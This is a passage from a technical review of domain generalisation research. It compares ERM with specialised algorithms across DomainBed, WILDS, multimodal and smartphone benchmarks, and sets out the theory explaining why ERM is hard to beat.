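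MMD dropped from 66.8 in the first version to 63.3. Most of the change comes from DomainNet, where its accuracy fell from 39.4 to 23.4 with a standard error of 9.5, which suggests that at least one repetition had very low accuracy. A comparison of single runs could therefore have ranked MMD almost anywhere.

Kim and colleagues' new method, SelfReg, pulls together the features of images in the same class. It averages 67.3, again within a point of ERM. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similarly small lead for EQRM over ERM on five of these datasets, and warns that average performance alone can mislead.

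### WILDS and the comparisons of 2021

DomainBed has few domains per dataset, and several are artificial, so its result might not carry over to real shifts. Koh and colleagues compared CORAL, IRM and Group DRO with ERM on WILDS, and these algorithms did not consistently beat ERM there either. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of ERM a persistent puzzle. The benchmarks it lists as agreeing with DomainBed include WILDS, a later extension of WILDS, and a study of federated learning, in which each domain's data stay with their owner.

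The iWildCam risks reported earlier are consistent with this, since CORAL's mean risk was only slightly lower than ERM's and Group DRO's was higher. The main exception in WILDS is CivilComments, where Group DRO raised the lowest accuracy across demographic groups, but that dataset tests subpopulation shift rather than domain generalisation.

Two studies from 2021 qualified the finding. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 networks. They found progress over plain ERM, mainly from pretraining and data augmentation, but the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye and colleagues grouped datasets by which of two kinds of shift was dominant and found that algorithms that did well on one kind had limitations on the other. Averaging results over mixed datasets can hide these differences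 between datasets and kinds of shift.

### Gains from averaging weights

The largest early improvements over DomainBed's ERM kept its loss function. *Weight averaging* saves the network's parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ at many points in training and uses their mean for prediction:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t$$

SWAD, which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages a network's parameters over an interval of training selected with validation data. DiWA averages the parameters of networks from separate training runs. Both methods still train each network to minimise the average loss.

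*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) collects results for five DomainBed datasets, leaving out the two versions of MNIST. ERM averages 64.2, CORAL 64.5, SWAD 66.9 and DiWA 68.0. Adding CORAL's penalty to SWAD raises its average to 67.3. SWAD's weight averaging therefore gained 2.7 points over ERM, while CORAL's feature alignment gained 0.3 on its own and 0.4 when added to SWAD.

Even the ERM baseline in such tables varies between runs. On the same five datasets, ERM scores 63.3 in the published DomainBed results and 64.2 here. CORAL's score of 64.5 comes from the DomainBed run, so it leads ERM by 1.2 points in that run but is only 0.3 points above the ERM score here.

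### ERM++

Teterwak and colleagues asked how far better training could take ERM itself. Their *ERM++* keeps the average loss and makes six changes for a ResNet-50:

- Training continues until accuracy on held-back training-domain images stops improving. The learning rate then drops to a tenth, and training ends at the third such point. The cap on steps is four times DomainBed's.
- Once the length and the learning rates are set, a second training run uses all the training-domain data, including the images held back in the first run.
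- The initial weights come from AugMix, a pretraining method that teaches a network to give consistent answers for distorted copies of an image.
- Weight averaging runs over the whole of training.
- For the first few hundred steps only the new final layer learns, which stops its large early errors from damaging the pretrained features.
- The normalisation layers use the statistics of each batch instead of frozen ones, which adds noise and so discourages overfitting.

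The full method averages 68.9 on the five datasets. Removing one change at a time gives these results:

| Change removed | Average accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | |
| Weight averaging | 65.9 | −3.0 |
| AugMix initial weights | 67.6 | −1.3 |
| Second run on all the data | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| Batch statistics in normalisation | 68.3 | −0.6 |
| Automatic training length | 68.4 | −0.5 |
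| Separate start for the final layer | 68.7 | −0.2 |

Weight averaging matters most, although one of the accuracies used for its row looks like a misprint. The five accuracies given for that run average 63.9, not 65.9, and a PACS accuracy of 82.3 instead of the printed 72.3 would explain the difference.

The best earlier method in the comparison scores 68.1. It combines SWAD with MIRO, a penalty that keeps the network's features informative about those of the pretrained network. Removing either the AugMix weights or the second run on all the data drops ERM++ below that score, and the earlier methods had neither advantage. Teterwak and colleagues reasonably defend the second run on the grounds that other methods also use the held-back images, to choose hyperparameters, but this doesn't make the comparison equal.

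With the ERM++ training procedure, MIRO scores 69.4 and DiWA 69.3, about half a point above ERM++ alone. When added to the older ERM, MIRO gained 1.7 points and DiWA 3.8, so most of their gain disappears with the stronger baseline. DiWA also takes about 15 times the training computation of a shortened ERM++ run, which scores 68.4.

The choice of initial weights can affect accuracy more than the choice of algorithm. Teterwak and colleagues compared four sets of ImageNet-pretrained weights for the same ResNet-50, and average accuracy on the five datasets ranged from 62.3% to 68.4% depending on the weights. In the first DomainBed table, the best and worst algorithms under training-domain validation differed by 1.7 points. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to choosing weights, since the set that did worst in new domains scored 80.4% on ImageNet and the set that did best scored 79.0%.

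### Large pretrained models

Plain ERM is much easier to beat when it starts from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the name of each class. Teterwak and colleagues report these accuracies for CLIP with a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network:

| Method | Office-Home | PACS | DomainNet | Terra Incognita | VLCS |
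|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 82.3 | 96.1 | 57.7 | 23.1 | 82.4 |
| ERM | 66.4 | 83.4 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 75.9 |
| MIRO | 82.5 | 95.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 82.5 |
| ERM++ | **85.9** | **96.2** | **61.1** | **59.5** | **83.2** |

Fine-tuning with ERM made CLIP worse on four of the five datasets. MIRO averages 73.7 and ERM only 61.1, a far larger gap than any in DomainBed. But ERM++ starts from the same weights, also minimises the average loss, and averages about 77. For transformers, ERM++ also restricts training to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. ERM therefore does poorly here because of the training procedure, which lets the network forget what it learned in pretraining.

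*Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) criticises ERM fine-tuning on the same grounds. Its method, GuiDG, trains a small set of prompts as an expert on each training domain and combines the experts, instead of fine-tuning one model on all the domains. The paper reports consistent improvements on seen and unseen domains. However, beating ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP is weak evidence for a new objective, because ERM++ also beats it without changing the objective.

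The pretraining data of these models may also cover the test domains. Teterwak and colleagues took 200 images from each dataset and searched for copies in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images that stands in for CLIP's training data. They found approximate duplicates for 8% of the images from Office-Home, 9% from PACS and 7.5% from DomainNet, but none for VLCS or Terra Incognita. A high score on PACS may therefore partly reflect exposure to sketches and cartoons during pretraining.

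They also tested two WILDS tasks for which the search found no copies, land use and tumour detection. CLIP without fine-tuning scored 19.7 on land use and 55.3 on tumour detection. ERM++ scored 48.2 and 93.7, and reached 54.8 and 95.9 when it started from DINOv2, a model pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images. Training on the source domains still accounts for much of the performance on images unlike those on the web.

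### New methods on the old image datasets

Researchers still claim clear improvements over ERM. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) propose RC-Align in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, for domains that differ both in how common each class is and in what its members look like. The method combines MLDG's simulated shifts, a form of mixup, and a loss that aligns features class by class. On four DomainBed datasets it averages 73.0, against 68.9 for ERM.

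The ERM scores in that comparison are identical to the published DomainBed ones, so the baseline is about five years older than the method. Other runs of ERM on the same datasets give a different impression of the gain:

| Method and source | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, DomainBed, first version | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 69.5 |
| ERM, DomainBed, published version | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 68.9 |
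| ERM, Gupta and Sethi | 85.9 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 47.1 | 70.1 |
| ERM++, Teterwak and colleagues | **89.8** | 78.0 | **74.7** | 51.2 | **73.4** |
| RC-Align, Yeom and colleagues | 87.5 | **81.0** | 70.9 | **52.6** | 73.0 |

RC-Align's mean is slightly lower than that of ERM++, though it does better on VLCS and Terra Incognita. The two differ in initial weights and training length, so we cannot tell from this comparison which loss is better. But it does show that better training of ERM can produce a gain as large as the one Yeom and colleagues report. They would need to run ERM with the same care before attributing their whole gain to the new loss.

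Their case is stronger when some classes are rare. On a version of Terra Incognita with very uneven class sizes, ERM averages 75.3 and RC-Align 83.9. BoDA, an earlier method for uneven classes, had already achieved most of that gain, scoring 83.0. ERM scores 97% on the corresponding version of PACS, compared with about 86% on a PACS style left out of training. This suggests that the test images in these experiments come from domains used in training.

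Gupta and Sethi ran a much more tightly controlled test, but of only one method, which divides the network's features by a learned number that can differ between training domains. They trained six variants, including ERM, on the same four datasets, holding out each domain in turn and using four random seeds, for a total of 384 runs. The full method averaged 1.61 points lower than ERM and did worse on all four datasets.

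They nevertheless claim no statistical evidence of a difference. If the method made no difference, each of the four dataset results would be equally likely to favour either side, and all four would favour the same side in 2 of the 16 possible patterns. The smallest two-sided p-value their test can give is therefore 0.125, however large the gap.

One of their controls runs the method's program with the scale fixed and all the extra losses switched off, leaving little except the classification loss. It still averages 1.7 points less than ERM. The program processes each domain's images separately, updates the normalisation statistics six times per step instead of once, and clips large gradients. None of these details is meant to help with new domains, but together with the fixed rescaling they accompany a larger gap than most of those between algorithms in DomainBed. Any comparison that runs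 a new method in one program and ERM in another risks confusing the effects of such details with those of the method.

### Tasks with several sensors

Controlled comparisons have recently moved beyond photographs. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialised methods. They ran each method with its default hyperparameters and ten random settings, then used training-domain validation to choose the best. They conclude that the specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is consistently the best.

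Their own figures support the second conclusion better than the first. The table shows ERM and MOOSA, one of the specialised methods, when several domains are available for training:

| Task | Inputs | ERM | MOOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | Video, audio | 59.8 | 63.8 |
| Kitchen actions | Video, optical flow | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| Kitchen actions | Audio, optical flow | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen actions | All three | 63.0 | 67.5 |
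| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | Video, audio | 68.9 | 71.0 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | Video, optical flow | 68.1 | 71.3 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | Audio, optical flow | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | All three | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Motor faults | Vibration, sound | 69.9 | 78.2 |
| Sentiment | Video, audio, text | 65.6 | 66.6 |

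MOOSA beats ERM in all ten comparisons, by 3.5 points on average and by 8.3 on motor faults. In six of the eight comparisons on action recognition, ERM has the lowest mean accuracy of all nine methods. Among studies that tuned every method in the same way, this one gives the clearest evidence against the usual finding that ERM is hard to beat. However, the tables give no error bars, and the ten comparisons are not independent because eight of them come from two datasets.

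Their implications for domain generalisation are less clear. MOOSA trains the network to predict one kind of input from another and to solve jigsaw puzzles made from several inputs. It also stops one kind of input from dominating. These techniques could help a network combine sound and video even when the domain doesn't change. JAT, which does try to make features indistinguishable across domains, gains 0.5 to 4.1 points over ERM in these ten comparisons.

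The methods' rankings also change between tasks. MBCD is among the best on kitchen-action videos but scores 69.1 on motor faults, slightly below ERM and the lowest of the nine methods. On sentiment, four of the eight specialised methods have a lower mean accuracy than ERM.

### Recognising activities from smartphones

The largest of these studies is *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026). The task is to identify a person's activity, such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs, from three seconds of their phone's motion data. One set of experiments holds out each of six datasets in turn, and the other holds out each of four places on the body where people carried the phone. Napoli and Borin trained four kinds of network with 13 objectives, five ways of setting the initial weights and four options for the architecture. They ran every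 combination with several hyperparameter settings and three random seeds, for a total of 410,400 runs.

When only the objective changed, no alternative significantly beat ERM across the four networks. On new datasets, several alternatives were significantly worse than ERM. ERM++ did best, but its gain of 0.8 points was not significant. On new phone positions, no objective differed significantly from ERM.

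Averaged over all hyperparameter settings, V-REx scored 7.0 points lower than ERM on new datasets, CORAL 2.0 lower and Group DRO 1.6 lower. On new phone positions, V-REx scored 1.0 point lower than ERM, CORAL scored the same and Group DRO scored 0.4 higher. V-REx is therefore a riskier choice than ERM for someone with little opportunity to tune.

Changes outside the objective helped more. The most useful was DDG, which builds new network filters for each input by mixing several templates. With ordinary ERM, it raised accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points, a significant gain. On one transformer, it added 5.7 points for new datasets and 6.5 for new positions. Pretraining on unlabelled motion data from the source domains raised accuracy on new positions by 1.9 points.

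Combinations did better. ERM++ with DDG gained 2.9 points on new datasets, and adding a form of pretraining to those two gained 4.9 on new positions. Three changes that were neutral or harmful on their own raised one network's accuracy on new positions by 5.8 points when combined. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on the test domains, and part of the winner's lead in such a ranking is luck. Both winners also minimise an average loss, so their gains are evidence for better architectures and training rather than a different objective.

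Napoli and Borin also measured how much accuracy they lost by selecting checkpoints on source validation data. In each run, they compared the checkpoint that was most accurate on that data with the one that was most accurate on the test domain. For the ten best combinations that changed objective, initial weights and architecture together, the checkpoints selected on source validation data beat ERM by an average of 2.3 points on new datasets, while those selected on the test domain beat it by 4.3. On new phone positions, the gains were 2.0 and 7.6 points.

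This oracle has more options than DomainBed's, which was limited to 20 queries and did not allow selection among checkpoints. Here about 100 checkpoints are available in every run, and the best of 100 noisy scores is higher than a typical one even if all the checkpoints are equally good. Still, the gap is much wider for phone positions than for datasets, and the positions also differ more from one another, as shown by a simple classifier that separates two positions more easily than two datasets.

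## Why empirical risk minimisation is hard to beat

The comparisons show that specialised algorithms seldom beat ERM by much, but not why. Perhaps no algorithm could do much better without knowing more about the new domains. Two groups of theorists have tried to prove this.

### A game in which ERM is optimal

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove it for their repeated game, in which the learner updates its predictor after every round. Both players know a fixed list of domains, and a round has three steps:

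1. The learner chooses parameters $\theta_t$.
2. The opponent, having seen them, chooses a mixture of the listed domains.
3. The learner suffers the risk $f_t(\theta_t)$ in that mixture and learns the whole function $f_t$, as if it had received unlimited labelled data.

After $T$ rounds the learner's regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta_t)\;-\;\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta)$$

ERM in this game means choosing the parameters with the lowest total risk over all the mixtures so far.

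Suppose the task is to guess a number, with squared loss, and the right answer is always 0 in one domain and always 1 in the other. If a fraction $\lambda_t$ of the mixture in round $t$ comes from the second domain, a guess of $\theta$ has a risk of $(\theta-\lambda_t)^2+\lambda_t(1-\lambda_t)$. ERM guesses the average of the past fractions, and its regret is exactly $\sum_t(\theta_t-\lambda_t)^2/t$. If the opponent always plays the same domain, ERM is right from the second round onwards and its regret stops growing. If the opponent alternates between the domains and ERM's first guess is ½, its regret is about 2.4 after 1,000 rounds. No opponent can make the regret over those rounds exceed $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{1000}$, which is about 7.5.

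For any strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), ERM's regret grows no faster than $\log T$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee slower growth, because the opponent can always force a regret of at least

$$\frac{g^2\,\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\,\log T$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the risks, and $g$ is the steepest slope that the opponent can guarantee whatever parameters the learner chooses. The result was surprising because earlier theory had found the same growth rate against an opponent free to pick any strongly convex loss, whereas this opponent can only mix domains that the learner already knows.

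ERM is optimal here only in the rate of growth. In the guessing game, $g$ is 1 and the curvature is 2, so the lower bound is $(\log T)/32$, or 0.22 after 1,000 rounds. ERM's upper bound of 7.5 is about 35 times as high. If one predictor is best in every domain, $g$ is zero and the lower bound disappears.

The learner does worse when the opponent can use negative weights, as in risk extrapolation. If the opponent sees each of the learner's choices before making its own, no learner can drive its regret per round to zero. The proof makes this result less worrying, because with a minimum weight of −1 it compares the learner with a predictor whose squared loss is −10 in some rounds, which is impossible in a real domain. If the opponent has to fix its whole sequence of choices in advance, every learner's regret still grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt T$ is 100 after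 10,000 rounds, while $\log T$ is about 9. A noisy variant of ERM achieves the $\sqrt T$ rate by adding a random linear function of the parameters to the total risk before minimising it, although the minimisation may be computationally infeasible.

These results do not apply directly to DomainBed, because neural networks do not have strongly convex losses and the benchmark gives the learner no labels from the test domain and no second attempt. A learner can also have low regret but high risk. Against the alternating opponent, the best fixed guess is ½, which has a risk of 0.25 in every round, and ERM only approaches that risk. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves infer from ERM's failures in practice that reweighting known domains may be the wrong model of how new ones differ.

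### Lower bounds for a single deployment

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, a reworked version of Li and colleagues' paper, study the more usual case in which a learner trains once, on $N$ random domains with $m$ examples each. Write $R_Q(f)$ for the mean risk of $f$ under the meta-distribution $Q$, and $\mathcal A(S)$ for the predictor that algorithm $\mathcal A$ learns from training data $S$. The *minimax excess risk* is

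$$\min_{\mathcal A}\;\max_{Q}\;\Big\{\mathbb E_S\big[R_Q(\mathcal A(S))\big]-\min_f R_Q(f)\Big\}$$

It measures how far even the best algorithm falls short of the best predictor in the class on the problem where that gap is largest.

One part of the proof uses an extreme kind of domain, a single image repeated many times. Suppose there are six such domains, all equally likely, and a coin toss decides each image's label. The probability that a learner with three training domains has not seen the next domain's image is $(5/6)^3$, or 58%. On average it mislabels half of these unseen images, so its expected error is at least 29%, whatever algorithm it uses and however many copies of each image it has. Yet a network that can fit any labels on six images can classify all of them correctly.

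Their general bounds use the Rademacher complexity $C_k$ of the class on $k$ examples, computed here from predictions of 1 or −1. For the error rate, the minimax excess risk lies between

$$\frac{C_{2mN}+C_{2N}}{4}-\frac{C_{mN}+C_N}{8}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{mN}+C_N$$

ERM achieves the upper value. (The published lower value is twice as large because the proof omits a factor of one half when it rewrites the error rate as a product of label and prediction.) For typical classes, $C_k$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$, so both values shrink as $1/\sqrt{mN}+1/\sqrt N$, and no algorithm can improve on ERM's rate.

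Gouk and colleagues conclude that no method can substantially outperform ERM, and they describe the constants as relatively close. But when $C_k$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt k$, the upper value is about 19 times the lower one. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of domains, an algorithm could need hundreds of times fewer domains than ERM's guarantee requires without contradicting the bounds. Li and colleagues were more careful in their version, where they counted a better constant as a real improvement.

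The worst case may be a problem of no practical interest, such as classifying six repeated images. Gouk and colleagues accept this and repeat the analysis for two narrower sets of problems. In one, any two domains lie within a distance $\sigma$ of each other, so no predictor's risk differs by more than $\sigma$ between them. Hospitals whose slides come 90% from a common population and 10% from a local one satisfy this with $\sigma=0.1$. Under this condition, ERM's excess risk is at most $C_{mN}+\sigma$, even with very few domains. The corrected lower bound on the part due to new domains is about $\sigma/8$ for a flexible class, so the constants in the upper and lower bounds again differ.

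In the other set, no input is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another, so every input that can occur in one domain can occur in all of them. ERM's excess risk is then at most a complexity term multiplied by $\rho$, plus $\rho-1$ times the training error. With $\rho=5$ and a training error of 2%, the second part is 8 percentage points. With no training error, it is zero, and enough data from a single domain would make the excess risk small. PACS violates the condition, since a pencil sketch is very unlikely to appear among photographs. The bound is also not useful for a network that can fit any labels, because the complexity term is too large.

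All three analyses assume covariate shift, in which the probability of a label given the input is the same in every domain. This restricts the general result less than it seems, because a lower bound for a small set of problems also holds for any larger set that contains it, and Li and colleagues prove ERM's upper bound for any meta-distribution. The more important restriction is that the bounds apply only to the mean risk over domains from the same population as the training domains, so they do not show that ERM is hard to beat on the maximum risk or a quantile of the risk.

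An algorithm that reliably beats ERM on the mean by more than a constant factor must therefore rest on an assumption that excludes the hard problems. It could assume that a known transformation, such as rotation, never changes the label, and use a class in which every predictor ignores that transformation. Gouk and colleagues stress that every predictor in the class must be invariant, because using the training data to select invariant predictors, as IRM and V-REx try to do, does not give the same guarantee. Alternatively, it could assume a causal structure, which Li and colleagues consider the most likely route to extrapolation without more data, or use unlabelled inputs from the new domain. Without such help, it needs more training domains. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* reaches the same conclusion from its own lower bound, which shows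 that the number of training domains must grow at least polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ to get within $\epsilon$ of the best possible classifier.

### Model complexity

The proofs apply equally to every algorithm, but algorithms get different scores. Li and colleagues suggest that these differences are mostly due to how strongly each algorithm happens to regularise the network.

To test this, they needed a model with a single dial for complexity. They took fixed features from DINO, an image network that learns without labels, and trained a linear support vector machine on them by minimising

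$$\frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_w(x_i),y_i)+\lVert w\rVert^2$$

A small $C$ means strong regularisation, which keeps the weights $w$ small and the classifier simple. In tests of values from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{10}$ on six datasets, accuracy first rose and then fell as $C$ increased. The best $C$ for a held-out domain was always lower than the best $C$ for new images from the training domains. A classifier can overfit to its training domains as well as to its training images, so it needs stronger regularisation when the domain is new. Accuracy in the worst held-out domain peaked at nearly the same $C$ as average accuracy, so choosing $C$ by a worst-case instead of an average-case objective made little difference.

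They then trained small two-layer networks with ERM and seven other algorithms, including CORAL, IRM and V-REx, using five random hyperparameter settings for each. They measured each network's complexity from the size of its weights and how far they moved during training. Accuracy again tended to be highest at intermediate complexity, regardless of the algorithm. Networks saved every 300 steps during ERM training alone covered a similar range of accuracies, about six points on PACS. Stopping ERM earlier or later could therefore change the result as much as switching algorithms.

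This is good evidence that a comparison with badly tuned regularisation is a poor test of the algorithms. It is weaker evidence that complexity explains everything, because there were only five settings per algorithm and the complexity measure does not reflect what a network has learned. On Colored MNIST, the only difference that matters is whether a network relies on colour or shape, and two networks that differ in this way may have weights of the same size.

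The theory also has a practical consequence for model selection. A held-out training domain gives an unbiased estimate of the mean risk in new domains, while held-back images from the training domains give an optimistic one. Yet in DomainBed, leave-one-domain-out validation did slightly worse. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with their linear classifiers, on features from a larger and a smaller DINO network:

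| Dataset | Larger, held-out domain | Larger, held-back images | Smaller, held-out domain | Smaller, held-back images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | **74.3** | 70.6 | **73.0** | 71.6 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | **80.5** | 80.4 | **80.6** |
| Office-Home | **73.6** | 73.1 | 72.2 | **72.3** |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | **97.2** | 95.3 | **94.5** | 91.3 |
| Terra Incognita | **45.4** | 38.8 | **37.1** | 33.1 |

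Selection on a held-out domain gains up to 6.6 points and never loses more than 0.2. On Terra Incognita with the larger network, it chose a $C$ about 250 times smaller. Li and colleagues call the result decisive and attribute DomainBed's different finding to noise, arguing that 20 random settings are too few to tune a deep network accurately. They may well be right, but the method has no advantage on VLCS or Office-Home, and fine-tuning a whole network involves the same noise that affected DomainBed. The experiment therefore shows that selection on a held-out domain is better when tuning is accurate, but doesn't establish whether this holds on an ordinary tuning budget.

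Hyperparameter choices can also leak information from the test domain into a comparison meant to exclude it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that researchers may have chosen the range of settings to search after seeing test results, and that DomainBed's protocol lets an algorithm use different settings for each test domain, which a deployed model cannot do. Either practice could give a heavily tuned method a small lead over ERM.

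### Penalties that raise the training loss

Regularisation can also be too strong. A predictor's risk in a new domain is its risk in the training domains plus the gap between the two. Most specialised algorithms add a penalty to shrink the gap. In *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, Sener and Koltun (2023) argue that the penalty often raises the training risk by more than it reduces the gap.

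Their method, *satisficing domain generalisation* (SDG), keeps the penalty but does not let it worsen the average loss. Ideally it would find, among all predictors with the lowest training loss, the one with the smallest penalty. Large networks have many such predictors, so the penalty can still affect which one is chosen. In practice, the update at step $t$ may differ from the gradient of the average loss by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. The penalty therefore has most influence early in training, and by the end the updates are almost those of ERM. To make the calculation feasible, the algorithm either follows ERM's gradient or reverses its sign for each parameter.

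They tested it on seven WILDS datasets. Two of these are new here: Py150, where the task is to complete Python code and the domains are software repositories, and PovertyMap, where the task is to estimate wealth from satellite images of different countries. Each dataset has its own score, and higher is always better:

| Dataset | ERM, seen | ERM, new | CORAL, seen | CORAL, new | CORAL with SDG, seen | CORAL with SDG, new |
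|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 43.5 | 32.8 | 48.1 | **34.6** |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 95.4 | 59.5 | 95.5 | **75.2** |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.8 | **27.2** | 18.4 | 17.9 | 28.3 | 25.8 |
| FMoW | 58.3 | 32.8 | 55.0 | 31.0 | 56.0 | **33.9** |
| Amazon | 57.3 | **53.8** | 55.1 | 52.9 | 56.6 | 53.7 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 65.9 | 75.4 | **68.3** |
| PovertyMap | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.60 | **0.49** |

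On the molecules, the satellite images of land use, the product reviews and the Python code, CORAL has a smaller gap between seen and new domains than ERM, but it scores so much lower on seen domains that it also does worse on new ones. These results fit their explanation. The Camelyon17 result does not, because CORAL does better than ERM at the training hospitals and far worse at the new one.

SDG improves CORAL on all seven datasets. Sener and Koltun write that CORAL then beats ERM on six, but by their own figures it beats ERM on only five, since it trails by 0.1 on Amazon. Several of its leads are within the reported variation between runs. On DomainBed, SDG raised V-REx's average from 65.6 to 67.7, compared with 66.6 for ERM. More than half of that gain came from DomainNet, the largest of the datasets, where V-REx had scored only 33.6. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*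 (2022) also lists underfitting the training set among the ways such methods fail.

SDG is slow because it needs a separate gradient for each domain. An epoch on Camelyon17 took 72 minutes instead of 19, although Sener and Koltun gave all methods the same total time. They also acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that SDG makes sense only if a single predictor can be the best in both seen and new domains. In the toxin example, a rule against raising the training loss would exclude the causal predictor, which IRM is designed to find.

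### Networks that fit every training example

Penalties can change a predictor too much, but reweighting the training data can fail to change it at all. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found one reason. They studied a worst-case objective in which an adversary may reweight single examples, within a limit $\delta$ on how far the weights stray from 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversary can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones. For a common measure of distance, the Pearson divergence, a predictor with an error rate of $p$ then has a worst-case error of

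$$p+\sqrt{\delta\,p(1-p)}$$

until this reaches 1. With $\delta=0.5$, error rates of 10% and 12% become 31% and 35%. The worst-case figures are higher, but the order of the predictors is the same, so minimising the worst case selects the same classifier as minimising the ordinary error. In training, where a smooth loss replaces the error rate, Hu and colleagues show that the reweighting amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, which mainly makes it more sensitive to outliers.

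This argument does not apply to group weights, because all examples in a group must share one weight. Under the same divergence, and for moderate $\delta$, the worst case over groups is the mean risk plus $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation of risk across groups. In the ten-domain example with $\delta=0.5$, this gives 16.9 for A, 18 for B and 14.9 for C, so the objective selects C although A has the lowest mean. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on census records, reweighting single examples left the worst-case error over classes at 30.4%, the same as for ERM. Reweighting whole classes cut it to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The experiment used linear models, which could not fit all the training data.

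A large network can often reach almost no loss on every training example, and group weights then lose their effect. Every group has almost no risk, so the average and the maximum are both close to their lowest possible values, and the group DRO objective does not favour one such network over another. This is why Sagawa and colleagues had to regularise strongly or stop early to get their large gain on Waterbirds.

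Training still ends at one particular network, and a small example shows why the weights on the training examples may not change which one. Let two photographs have the features $x_1=(1,0,1)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ and the labels 1 and 0. Gradient descent on a linear model, starting from zero, only adds multiples of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the parameters, so the result is $ax_1+bx_2$ for some $a$ and $b$. A perfect fit requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=0$, and the only solution is $a=\tfrac23$ and $b=-\tfrac13$. If the second photograph has ten times the weight, gradient descent takes a different path to the same solution.

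In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove results of this kind for a family of reweighting methods that includes Group DRO, using overparameterised linear models and, approximately, very wide networks. They also find that regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to lower training accuracy noticeably.

The same reasoning applies to some penalties. When every training risk is zero, the variance of those risks, which V-REx penalises, is zero too. With squared loss, the IRMv1 derivative $\mathbb E[(f-Y)f]$ is also zero in every domain once $f$ equals $Y$ on all the training data. CORAL's penalty can still be positive, because the covariance of the features can differ between domains even when the network fits them all perfectly.

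Perfect fitting does not explain every case in which another objective tied with or lost to ERM. Group DRO did much worse than ERM on DomainNet and iWildCam, so its weights clearly changed the predictor. The perfect-fitting argument applies better to small datasets and long training, while Sener and Koltun's applies better to large datasets that the network has not fully fitted.

### Good features and a poor last layer

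Most specialised algorithms are designed to improve the featuriser, on the assumption that ERM learns the wrong features. Two papers from 2022 suggest that ERM's features are often good enough and that the final linear layer combines them badly.

Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds has one feature that identifies the kind of bird correctly 90% of the time and another that identifies the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the training images. If the two features' errors in predicting the bird are independent, the best linear classifier gives the background more weight and uses the background to decide whenever the two disagree. Its training error is 5%, but it misclassifies every bird on an unusual background. Retraining only the last layer, on images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, reduces the background's weight to zero and gives an error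 of 10% on every combination of bird and background.

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained the last layer of ordinary ERM networks on a small set with balanced groups. Their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about as high as Group DRO's. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) ran a similar test on domain generalisation benchmarks in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They kept ERM's features and fitted the last layer with labels from the test domain, which raised accuracy well above that of existing algorithms. If ERM's features already contain that much information, a penalty that reshapes the featuriser targets the wrong part of the network.

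Both experiments use data that a developer in domain generalisation does not have. Balancing the groups requires knowing which feature is spurious and having images that break the pattern, and once labels from the new hospital are available, the problem is no longer domain generalisation. The experiments show where the fault is but not how to correct it in advance. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* proposes rescaling each domain's features to a common mean and covariance, then fitting a single linear classifier across all domains. Like feature alignment, this method depends on an assumption about how domains differ.

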